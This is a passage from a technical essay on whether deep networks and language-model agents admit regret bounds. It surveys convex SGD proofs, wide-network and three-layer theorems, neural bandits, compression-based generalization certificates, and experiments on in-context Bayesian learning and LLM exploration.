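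If learning mechanics succeeds, researchers may understand deep learning very well without ever finding the bound that Kosoy expects. Whether that is enough depends on what they want the theory for. A prediction that a network will misclassify 2 percent of images can be very accurate without identifying which images. An engineer who worries about one rare disaster needs a bound that holds in that particular case. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and an adversary may be able to construct such a case.

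They describe singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal. The two camps are therefore closer than the argument over whether SGD is Bayesian can make them seem. Both study how the shape of the loss guides training, and want to predict what a network will learn. Neither has yet produced a bound on how much a trained agent can get wrong.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Kosoy replied to Byrnes that any kind of algorithm might satisfy a regret bound, and this also applies to agents trained by gradient descent. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, for example, keep no posterior, but their worst-case regret bounds also limit their Bayesian regret. Path dependence, learned features and balanced weights are facts about how gradient descent works, and none of them rules out a regret bound.

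This reply is correct, and it refutes the argument that Bayesian guarantees can't apply to SGD because SGD isn't Bayesian. But accepting it means giving up the easiest way to prove that they do apply, which was to show that SGD samples from the posterior. If the mechanism is different, we need separate evidence that SGD's behaviour is close enough to Bayesian, which is a demanding standard.

In the 2020 experiment, SGD's average error was 0.27 percentage points higher than that of the Bayesian samples. If both rates stayed the same, SGD would make 2,700 extra mistakes per million images, and its regret relative to the Bayesian samples would grow in proportion to the number of images. Regret could vanish in the sense that Kosoy requires only if the gap closed as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues did find closer agreement with 20,000 training images than with 1,000, which is encouraging,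 but a trend over that range doesn't show how fast the gap closes or whether it closes completely. Their test images also came from the same collection as the training images, and two networks that agree on a hundred digits can still behave very differently on letters.

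## Guarantees proven directly for gradient-trained networks

Gradient descent has its own regret bound, whose proof uses no prior or posterior. The proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the weights, which means that between any two points on the loss's graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. A convex loss can be shaped like a single bowl but can't have two separate valleys.

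Let θₜ be the weights at step t, gₜ the gradient of that step's loss, and θ* any fixed setting of the weights that we choose as a benchmark. The update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ. If we expand the squared distance from the new weights to the benchmark, we get

|θₜ₊₁ − θ*|² = |θₜ − θ*|² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²|gₜ|².

Moving the middle term to the left and dividing by 2η gives

gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) = (|θₜ − θ*|² − |θₜ₊₁ − θ*|²)/(2η) + η|gₜ|²/2.

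A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the loss at θₜ minus the loss at θ* is at most gₜ·(θₜ − θ*). When we add up all T steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. If the benchmark is within a distance D of the starting point and no gradient is longer than G, then

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The best step size is η = D/(G√T), which makes the two terms equal and the total DG√T. For D = 10, G = 1 and a million steps, the step size is 0.01 and regret is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step on average. Like the mixture bound, this is a best-in-class guarantee that holds for every sequence of data, including one chosen by an adversary.

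### The step that fails for a deep network

Every step of the proof is algebra that holds for any network, except the step about the tangent, which requires the loss to be convex in the weights. A network with two weights that computes y = u·w·x can violate this requirement. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute y = x, but their midpoint, (0, 0), predicts zero for every input. If the correct output is y = x, the midpoint has a higher loss than either setting, which is impossible for a convex loss.

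Suppose SGD starts at (0, 0), every example has x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so the tangent inequality fails, because it would require 0.5 to be at most 0. SGD never moves, so its regret after a million steps is 500,000, while the formula with D = √2 and G = 1 gives a limit of 1,414.

Engineers avoid this starting point by choosing the initial weights at random, but larger networks have the same problem everywhere. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes, but averaging the weights from before and after the swap usually does.

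Most of the proof still works if the network is very wide. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and its prediction is the sum of their outputs, each with a random sign, divided by √m. To change the prediction by 1, training needs to move each neuron's weights by only about 1/√m, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. The effect of curvature depends on the square of each movement, so it totals about m × 1/√m × 1/m = 1/√m, or 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. A wide network's prediction is therefore almost linear in its weights near their starting point. Since the usual losses are convex in the prediction, the loss is almost convex in the weights there.

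If the tangent inequality holds up to an error of ε, the same derivation gives a regret of at most DG√T + εT. The second term grows in proportion to T unless we use wider networks for longer runs. If ε were exactly 1/√m, keeping εT below 1 for a million steps would take 10¹² neurons in each layer, far more than any real network has.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the standard result on fitting the training data. If the width of each layer is polynomial in the number of examples, gradient descent from a suitably scaled random initialization finds an approximate global minimum of the training loss in polynomial time. Such a network can also fit random labels, so this theorem alone does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

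The wide regime, the extreme case of the "lazy" training described earlier, also excludes feature learning. Theorists describe it with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly two inputs' predictions respond to changes in the weights. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) cites a comparison on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten categories. A standard deep network classified 96 percent of the photographs correctly, while the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network classified 77 percent correctly. A theorem about the tangent kernel does not cover whatever reduces the error from 23 percent to 4 percent.

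Telgarsky (2021) explains in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* that theorists understand gradient-trained networks only very near the start of training or very late in it. The networks used in practice seem to lie in between.

### Kosoy's lead, the theorem on three layers

Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem on three-layer networks covers some of this middle ground. The weights move too far from their starting values for the linear approximation to hold, so the proof uses a quadratic approximation that includes the interaction between the two hidden layers.

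In these theorems, the learner is a network of ReLU units, and the benchmark is a smaller network, called the target, whose neurons compute smooth functions such as sines, exponentials or low-degree polynomials. The theorems assume almost nothing about the data except that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. They don't require any target to fit the data perfectly, so they are best-in-class guarantees.

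For two layers, the algorithm is plain SGD on the hidden weights. The network's expected loss, averaged over the training run, is at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the expected loss of the best target. The number of steps T grows as 1/ε², so ε shrinks as 1/√T and total regret grows as √T, as in the convex case. The required width is polynomial in 1/ε, so a guarantee over more steps again needs a wider network.

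The three-layer theorem applies to a less natural algorithm, which adds random noise to the weights, penalizes weights that are unevenly spread across neurons, and gradually scales the whole network down. With probability at least 99 percent, the final expected loss is at most (1 + γ)·OPT + ε₀, where OPT is the best target's loss and γ is a constant of up to 1/4. If OPT is 0.1 and γ is 0.25, the bound allows the network to lose 0.025 more per example than the best target, however small ε₀ is. The theorem therefore guarantees vanishing regret in Kosoy's sense only if OPT is zero.

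In return, the class of targets is richer. It includes, for example, cos(100a)·e^(100b), where a and b are two different linear functions of the input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say a three-layer network can learn this function efficiently, but they don't know how a two-layer network could.

The theorems do not apply directly to targets made of ReLU units, although the learner itself is made of them. The paper's best smooth approximation of a ReLU unit has a complexity that grows exponentially in 1/ε. The constants are also very large. Even for the simplest possible target, a single neuron that computes a linear function, the two-layer formula requires about 10¹⁸ steps if one constant is set to 10,000, as the paper suggests. This estimate uses the loosest accuracy that the theorem covers and leaves out the factors hidden by its notation.

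This result is progress towards the bound that Kosoy wants, because it proves that SGD learns a specific class of functions, using a network whose hidden layers contribute to the learning. But it is about prediction from independent examples, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions change what it sees.

### Choosing treatments with a neural network

A contextual bandit is closer to an agent. Before each choice, the learner sees information about the situation, such as the patient's age and test results. In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Ban and colleagues (2024) train a wide network by gradient descent to predict how badly each treatment would turn out, and use its predictions to choose one.

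They rely on an earlier method that turns any good predictor into a good decision-maker. The program usually picks the treatment with the best prediction, but it sometimes tries each of the others, less often the worse its prediction. In a common version with ten treatments, a treatment that looks worse by Δ is chosen with probability 1/(10 + cΔ), where c is a constant. With c = 1,000, a treatment that looks 40 percentage points worse goes to about one patient in 410. This rule sets a minimum rate for every treatment, whereas the policy gradient program from the previous section could almost stop trying treatment A after some early bad luck.

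If the network's predictions have regret R over T patients, then the decisions among K treatments have regret of at most order √(KTR). The near-convexity argument gives R of order √T. For ten treatments and a million patients, the bound is then 100,000 lost recoveries, ignoring constants. Deb and colleagues reduce R to order log T by adding a small random perturbation to the network's predictions, which gives the loss a single lowest point. This lowers the bound to about 11,750 lost recoveries. Their algorithms also did better than earlier neural bandit algorithms on several data sets.

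The proof requires a width polynomial in T, a benchmark close to the initial weights, and a positive definite tangent kernel, which the network has as long as no two descriptions are the same. It also requires the expected outcome to be a fixed function of the description. This last assumption is weak, because a wide enough network can match any function on a finite list of patients.

These assumptions look too weak for so strong a conclusion. Suppose the clinic has two treatments and every patient is unlike all the earlier ones. Before the clinic opens, a fair coin toss for each patient and treatment decides whether that treatment will work. Each treatment's outcome is then a fixed function of the patient's description. A policy that uses this function fails to cure only the 25 percent of patients whom neither treatment would cure. A learner can't predict the tosses, so it fails to cure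 50 percent, and its regret after a million patients is about 250,000. The formula √(KT log T) gives about 5,300. Either some factor hidden in the order notation grows with T for functions like this, or the theorem needs a restriction on the function that its statement leaves out.

The example is a version of the proof that no program can predict every sequence. In a related criticism, Deb and colleagues show that an adversary can choose contexts and rewards for which the regret bounds of two earlier algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, grow in proportion to T. A useful bound for neural bandits therefore has to specify which functions of the context are easy to learn, which can't be determined from the network's width.

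### Certifying a network by its file size

We can also prove a guarantee about a particular network after training it. The proof works for any network and any training method. Suppose first that we pick one network before seeing the data and then test it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error on those examples is more than s below its true error is at most e^(−2ns²).

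Training picks the network after seeing the data, so the limit must hold for all possible networks at once. We allow a total failure probability of δ and give each network h a share P(h) of it, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2ns²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for s shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

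Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to apply this. We train a network, compress it, and measure the size of the file. If the file has C bits, we can choose the shares so that ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2 ln C. The shares P(h) are formally a prior, but we use them only to calculate the bound. The network doesn't have to use a prior, and the truth doesn't have to be in the class. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound is looser but still holds.

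CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and we set δ to 5 percent, its true error is at most 26 percentage points above its training error. At about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the second term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Without compression, a network with a million 32-bit weights is more than 200 times that size.

The formula also passes the random-label experiment's test for theories of generalization. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, so it cannot be compressed below the limit.

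PAC-Bayes bounds, which belong to the same family, save bits by describing a distribution of good networks instead of a single one. If a thousand neighbouring weight settings work equally well, we don't need to specify which one, which saves about 10 bits. Formally, the KL divergence between the distribution we end up with and the prior replaces ln(1/P(h)).

Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used such methods to prove, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The simple formula above would give the same bound for a network without training errors only if the network fit into about 500 bytes.

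*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) analyses SGD on non-convex losses with no noise added to its steps. Its bounds depend on the path the weights take during training, so again we can calculate them only by training the network.

All these results bound the gap between training error and error on new examples from the same source. A regret bound would also guarantee, before training starts, that training will reach a low error. For an engineer who already has a trained network, though, a bound on that network's error on new examples is arguably more useful than a guarantee about the training process.

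### What a certificate for a language model covers

According to Wilson, researchers including Lotfi and Finzi have extended these bounds to language models with billions of weights. They had to account for log loss having no upper limit and for the tokens in a text depending on each other. Wilson adds that the recent bounds become tighter as models grow.

A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a model compresses to 4 billion bits and its training data contain a trillion tokens, which we treat as independent for simplicity. To limit the log loss, we mix the model's predictions with 1 percent of uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The largest possible loss is then 15.4 nats. Multiplying the square root in the formula by this range gives a gap of about 0.57 nats per token. The gap is small because the data contain 250 tokens for each bit of the compressed model.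 Uniform guessing loses 10.8 nats per token, so a model with a low training loss would have a certificate that is far from vacuous.

Such a certificate covers average loss on text from the training source. It leaves 0.57 nats per token unaccounted for, enough for the model to make the worst possible prediction on 3.7 percent of tokens, and those might be the tokens that matter most.

An agent built from the model also creates some of its own input. It writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, so it can reach situations that no training text describes. If each step has a 1 percent chance of taking it outside the material the certificate covers, the chance of this happening within 100 steps is 63 percent. A low loss also shows that the model predicts what people would write, but not that it chooses what would get the best result. For example, a model that perfectly predicts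 doctors' prescriptions will also predict their mistakes.

Training an agent on the situations it produces reduces the first problem. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that such online training still gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can occur.

### Whether generalization is already explained

Wilson concludes from these bounds that the supposed mysteries of deep learning are neither mysterious nor specific to neural networks, and that decades-old theories describe them. A learner with an extremely flexible hypothesis class can still generalize if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. He shows that a polynomial with increasing penalties on its higher-order terms fits simple data with a simple curve, yet can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 photographs with some wrong labels and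 still do reasonably well on new photographs.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* presents the random-label experiment as effectively ending explanations based on the simplicity of the class of networks that training can learn. Wilson agrees that measures of the whole class, such as how well it can fit random labels, don't explain generalization. But his bounds depend on the complexity of the one network that training found, so the experiment doesn't count against them.

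The bound takes the file size as given, so Wilson must separately explain why training finds a network that compresses well. He cites evidence that neural networks, especially large transformers, tend towards functions with short descriptions, and that real-world data have short descriptions too. He also argues that good solutions take up far more of weight space than bad ones, so the details of SGD matter less than people think. In one experiment he mentions, researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

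These are empirical findings about architectures and data, and the bounds don't imply them. Wilson says he isn't claiming that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists representation learning as something that does set it apart. He explains convincingly why a compressible network that fits its training data will do well on similar data. But he doesn't identify a class of problems on which training is guaranteed to produce such a network, which Kosoy's claim requires. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* goes further and argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and goals, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory.

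Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, come closer to a regret bound. They repeat the mixture derivation from the first section, but instead of keeping only one hypothesis from the sum, they keep all those whose average divergence from the truth is at most ε². If this neighbourhood has a total prior weight of W, the expected regret per example is at most

ε² + (1/n)·ln(1/W).

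The bound depends on how much of weight space is nearly right, not on the total number of weights. If the true function fixes d directions in weight space and leaves the others free, W is roughly ε^d and the best choice of ε² is d/(2n). With a million examples, the bound is about 0.004 nats per example for a function that fixes 1,000 directions and about 0.85 for one that fixes a million. In a linear model, all functions are about equally complex, while in a deep network simple functions occupy much more of weight space than complex ones.

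This explains well how a model with more weights than examples could have low regret. But the theorem's learner is a Bayesian mixture, and the theorem assumes that the true distribution is in the class. Feder and colleagues connect the theorem to practice by averaging several networks trained with Langevin noise. For ordinary SGD, the connection would again depend on the function claim from the previous section, which the experiments on small networks only partly support. Researchers also have to measure the volume of good weights for a real task, as they did for Pythia.

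### Parities, and networks built to learn anything

Some problems are easy for other algorithms but practically impossible for ordinary gradient training. Suppose each example is a string of 50 random bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of positions is odd or even. This labelling function is called a parity. Each example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, so a program that solves linear equations will almost always find the subset from 60 examples. A Bayesian mixture over all 2⁵⁰ subsets has a regret of at most 34.7 nats.

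Gradient descent fails because the gradient barely depends on the hidden subset. If the label y is 1 or −1 and f is the network's output, the gradient of half the squared error for each weight is the average of (f − y)·f′, where f′ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the average of y·f′ depends on the hidden subset. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with f′ add up to at most the mean square of f′. For a typical one of the 2⁵⁰ subsets, the correlation is therefore at most about 2⁻²⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁸) of the size of f′. Distinguishing this signal from sampling noise would take about 10¹⁵ examples.

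The gradient is thus almost the same whichever subset is correct, even though a small network can compute any of these parities. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021) uses parities to illustrate that deep networks tend to learn simple features that already help with prediction, and then build on them. If the data have no such features, training fails to make progress from the start. Parities lack these features because even knowing 49 of 50 relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer.

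Unlike the password game, which is hard for every learner, a parity is hard only because of the method. So a regret bound for standard networks can't cover everything that some efficient algorithm can learn, let alone everything with a short description. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also note that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably match even the best single sigmoid neuron on arbitrary data if the neuron's weights may be large. Their theorems therefore have to restrict the size of the target's weights.

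However, the argument about parities concerns gradients averaged over many examples. SGD can update the weights after a single example, whose gradient contains detailed information about it. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon used this in 2020 to prove that, for any problem some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, one can build a network of reasonable size that learns it by SGD. The initial weights are laid out like the circuits of a computer, and the updates store the examples in memory so that the circuits can run the efficient algorithm on them. Such a network can learn parities by solving the linear equations.

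Nobody would train such a network in practice, since its designer has to choose the learning algorithm and build it in. But the proof means that we can't derive a general limit from SGD training alone, nor a general guarantee, because ordinary networks trained the same way fail on parities. A theorem has to specify the architecture and the initial weights, and assume the data has some property that parities lack.

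Kosoy expects this property to involve compositionality, and Wilson expects it to be low complexity. A 50-bit parity has a very short description, so low complexity alone can't be enough. AISI asks for guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the largest current hardware. It suggests looking for a simplicity prior for which a computer can find both the best plan and the Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the description length. It knows of no earlier work on this question.

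## Whether trained networks learn like Bayesians within their context

The remaining way to get a bound is through the in-context learner. In Genewein and colleagues' training loop, the network with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian mixture over the training tasks, even though nobody gives it a prior or programs in Bayes' rule.

### Why the lowest average loss is Bayesian

Suppose engineers simulate a million clinics, and a treatment cures 80 percent of patients in half of the clinics and 40 percent in the other half. In the clinics where the first patient recovers, the second recovers (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16)/0.6 = 2/3 of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast, 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. A network that learns this frequency from the data makes the Bayesian forecast, whatever calculation it uses.

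The general proof covers whole records. Let w(h) be the share of training tasks of type h, and h(x) the probability of record x in such a task. The training data then contain record x with probability ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), which is the mixture's formula. If a network gives the record a probability of q(x), its average loss is Σ ξ(x) · (−ln q(x)), summed over all records. The mixture's average loss is the same sum with ξ(x) in place of q(x) inside the logarithm. The network's excess loss is therefore

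Σ ξ(x) · ln(ξ(x)/q(x)),

the KL divergence between the two. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. With z = q(x)/ξ(x), this means that the excess is never negative, and that it is zero only if q(x) = ξ(x) for every record the training tasks can produce.

The mixture bound also applies to a perfectly trained network, so its loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of a predictor built for any one task type that makes up a share w of the training data. The proof covers only the distribution of tasks the engineers trained on, and records no longer than those in training. A record that no training task could produce adds nothing to the training loss, so the network may respond to it in any way.

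Real networks are not perfectly trained. If a network loses e nats more per step than the mixture, its expected regret over T steps is the mixture's plus eT, so its regret per step no longer shrinks to zero. For the clinic with 1,024 hypotheses, the mixture's regret is at most 6.93 nats. With e = 0.001, the network's expected regret is at most 7.93 nats after 1,000 patients, but it could be about 1,007 nats after a million.

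The excess may also be uneven across tasks. If there are 1,024 equally common types of clinic, an average excess of 1 nat over 1,000 patients could come from an excess of 1,024 nats on one type and almost none on the rest. On that type, the network would do worse than a program that always predicts 50 percent, even though its average loss would look excellent. When a task type has a small share w, an exact mixture's regret on it increases by only ln(1/w), but an imperfect copy's error on it can be 1/w times the average error.

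### Networks that match the exact Bayesian answer

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training gets close to the optimum on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian answer. Ten were forecasting tasks, such as predicting the flips of a coin whose bias changes from one episode to the next, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, on 20-step episodes. They repeated the training ten times for each task and compared the trained networks with the exact Bayesian agent over 500 episodes.

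The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents, and in the illustrated examples they still did when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20. The bandit result is especially relevant to agents. A policy gradient method adjusted the networks' weights, and such methods can explore very poorly, as the clinic program with a single weight did. But the finished network explored well within each episode, because exploring had earned more reward on average across the training tasks.

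Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two agents. To play one of these bandits optimally when rewards are 0 or 1, an agent only needs to remember the number of successes and failures for each arm. They trained a second network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into these counts, and found that the counts reproduced its behaviour closely. Translating the counts into the recurrent network's state worked less well. They suggest this is because the network stores some details it doesn't need, such as whether heads came before tails.

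The result holds only if the network can represent the optimum and training finds it, as with the forecasters of Genewein and colleagues. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that saw only the last few steps, performance fell sharply on many tasks. They note that one or both conditions may fail on harder problems.

The training objective also determines how much exploration is optimal. In these bandits, each reward counted for 5 percent less than the one before, and the episode ended after 20 steps. An agent that is optimal for such episodes explores only when doing so raises its expected discounted reward over those 20 steps. In a clinic with a million patients, it could settle on a treatment far too early, and its regret could grow in proportion to the number of patients, even though it is Bayes-optimal for its training tasks.

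### When training departs from its own optimum

A Bayesian whose prior contains only the training tasks does badly on new ones. Suppose every training task is a noisy line through the origin with a slope of 1 or 3, and the new task has a slope of 2. The two permitted slopes fit the data about equally well, and the noise determines which fits better. The Bayesian usually becomes nearly certain of one of them, though both are wrong. A learner that allows any slope would soon estimate about 2.

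Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on pools of regression tasks and varied the number of tasks in the pool. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, and each training sequence contained 16 noisy examples from one task. The researchers compared the transformers with a Bayesian whose prior covered only the tasks in the pool, and with ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer when the coefficients follow a bell curve.

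With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian with the pool as its prior, doing well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like ridge regression instead of less, and it handled new tasks almost optimally. Its training loss was higher than that of the Bayesian with the pool as its prior, so it did better on new tasks because it had not minimized that loss.

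Too little repetition is an unlikely explanation. The standard run had 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, so with 32,768 tasks the transformer saw each one about 3,900 times. The researchers also trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its behaviour still changed at the same number of tasks. They suspect that something in training acts as a penalty on complicated solutions. This is plausible, because storing 32,768 tasks takes 262,144 coefficients, while ridge regression is one short calculation.

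The transformer's behaviour is Bayesian in a sense, despite the paper's title, with a prior wider than its training data. This helps anyone who deploys such a network, because every new task had zero weight in the training pool, so the inherited bound did not limit regret on it. The number of training tasks needed was also modest, roughly doubling each time the number of coefficients doubled, even though the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially.

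We can prove the bound from the training distribution only if the network minimizes its training loss, which the network in Raventós and colleagues' experiment did not do. We would have to find its effective prior by experiment. The result also depends on details of training. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the number of training tasks needed to produce it, and making a small transformer larger raised that number. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, so we cannot count the tasks in a language model's training data and compare the number with a threshold.

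### A consistency test for language models

We can't write down the mixture that language models should match, but we can test them for a property that certain Bayesian forecasters must have. Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering every cure rate equally likely. After 7 of the first 10 patients recover, she forecasts that the next one will recover with probability 8/12, or 0.667. If she imagines that he recovers, her forecast for the patient after him rises to 9/13. If she imagines that he doesn't, it falls to 8/13. Weighted by her own forecast, these average 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 0.667. Imaginary patients give her no information, so on average they don't change her forecast.

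Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property. They showed language models a series of data, had each model generate many continuations, and checked whether the later forecasts differed on average from the earlier ones. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100. On numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about the coin fell as it saw more flips. It fell more slowly than Bayes' rule requires for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to the required rate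 for Mistral and the largest GPT-3. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover all Bayesians. The property holds only for a forecaster who believes that the order of the data is irrelevant. A Bayesian can also fail the test if they think that the coin may change, or that a list of flips on a web page may end and a paragraph begin. Falck and colleagues expect something like this to affect long continuations. A small chance of leaving the pattern at each step adds up, so a model may pass over 25 steps and fail over 100. They reply that whoever presents the data knows that the order is irrelevant, and that a model that doesn't treat it as irrelevant has the wrong beliefs for the task.

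A model can fail the martingale test and still satisfy a regret bound. For example, a forecaster that reserves 1 percent of its probability for a change of subject at every step, and otherwise agrees with the exact Bayesian, loses 0.01 nats more per flip than the Bayesian if no change comes, or 10 nats over 1,000 flips. The martingale test can detect the inconsistency, but it doesn't measure the added loss. To find the model's regret, we would compare its log loss on the real flips with the log loss from predicting with the coin's true probability.

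### From predicting the best action to exploring

A similar argument applies to agents. Suppose we train a transformer on records of past actions and rewards to predict which action is best. The prediction with the lowest log loss is the posterior probability that each action is best. If the transformer then samples its actions from these probabilities, it is doing posterior sampling, although its posterior over tasks is only implicit, as *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains.

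*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trained such a model, called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on five-armed bandits and tested it on 200 new ones for 500 steps each. Its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest. The model explored without being trained to, because early in an episode it couldn't predict the best arm with confidence, so its random choices varied.

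The transformer can also learn to use structure that the algorithm behind its training data ignored. In another test, each arm's reward depended on a few hidden features. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use these features, but the transformer learned to use them and did almost as well as an algorithm that was given them in advance. With 1,000 arms and five features, the upper bound on the transformer's regret is about six times lower than the bound for that version of Thompson sampling, ignoring constants.

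Lee and colleagues prove that a transformer that fits its training distribution exactly behaves exactly like posterior sampling, provided the records meet a mild condition and the training includes a small change for tasks with more than one step. They derive a regret bound of order C·H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, for K episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. C is the largest ratio of a task's probability in deployment to its probability in training. If the agent is deployed in a single environment that made up a share w of the training tasks, C is 1/w, so the bound is again divided by w, and if that environment was absent from training, C is infinite.

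In practice, the transformer did well in some of those environments too. In one test, an agent searched a dark 10-by-10 room for a goal it couldn't see. The researchers kept 20 of the goals out of training. They then gave the agent records of random movement in rooms with these goals, and it earned an average reward of 61.5 per episode, compared with 1.1 for the random movement. This is evidence of generalization, but the bound doesn't explain it, because the theorem gives no guarantee for goals left out of training.

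The assumption of an exact fit also matters more for an agent than for a forecaster, because an agent's errors change the data it sees next. Suppose the transformer's choices diverge from exact posterior sampling by 0.001 nats per step, measured on the episodes that posterior sampling would produce. Over 500 steps, the divergence is 0.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can then differ by up to √(0.5/2), or 50 percentage points. If average rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the transformer could lose up to 250 more reward than posterior sampling, while choosing arms at random would lose only about 167 in these bandits. The general guarantee is therefore vacuous even for an error this small, although Lee and colleagues' transformer performed well.

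### Language models and regret

The text used to train language models records what people did and what they wrote about it, but rarely labels the best action. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models trained on such text make repeated decisions. In each round, the model assigned probabilities to a small number of actions and then saw the loss of every action, so it didn't need to explore. They compared the model's total loss with that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

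In most of the tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard algorithms with proven bounds. The difference in growth rates was clearer over longer runs. On random losses over 500 rounds, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85 when it was given a summary of the history instead of the full record, while one standard algorithm's regret grew as T^0.52. At these rates, a tenfold increase in rounds reduces GPT-4o's regret per round to about 71 percent of its earlier value and the algorithm's to about 33 percent. Both rates count as "no regret" in theory, but GPT-4o would need a far longer run to bring its average loss close to the benchmark.

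Park and colleagues then looked for sequences on which the models would do badly. In one classic example, the better action changes every round, so a simple learner that picks whichever action has done best so far will pick the worse one. GPT-4 followed the alternation and did well. When the researchers added noise to the pattern, they could no longer rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to time. The same happened when an opponent gave a loss of 10 to whichever action the model gave the higher probability, and 0 to the other. A model that puts 90 percent on one action each round then loses 9 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5. A learner with a worst-case regret bound would move towards giving both actions equal probability.

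Park and colleagues offer a hypothetical explanation for the successes. If the training text describes problems through noisy evidence but also contains good decisions, a model that predicts those decisions will behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm with a proven regret bound. The algorithm adds random noise to each action's past losses and picks the action with the lowest total. But the models' developers haven't published their training data, so we can't check whether it fits the assumption.

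They also trained transformers directly on a loss that measures regret and needs no labels for the best action. For a network with a single layer of self-attention, they prove that minimizing this loss can produce another known algorithm, follow-the-regularized-leader, whose regret bound holds for any sequence of losses and requires no prior. The regret of transformers trained this way grew slowly on the two kinds of sequence where GPT-4 had failed. It would be very useful to extend the theorem to deep networks and to prove that training reaches the optimum.

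### Failures to explore

When the model sees only the result of its own choice, it must explore, and earlier language models were poor at this. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in text. In the main problem, the model chose between five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. The researchers varied the wording, how they presented the history, and whether the model could reason before answering.

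The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason, and a summary of how often it had tried each button and the rewards from each. This summary contains the same counts that an optimal Bayesian agent keeps, so the researchers' software did part of the learning. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button in more than 60 percent of runs, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure.

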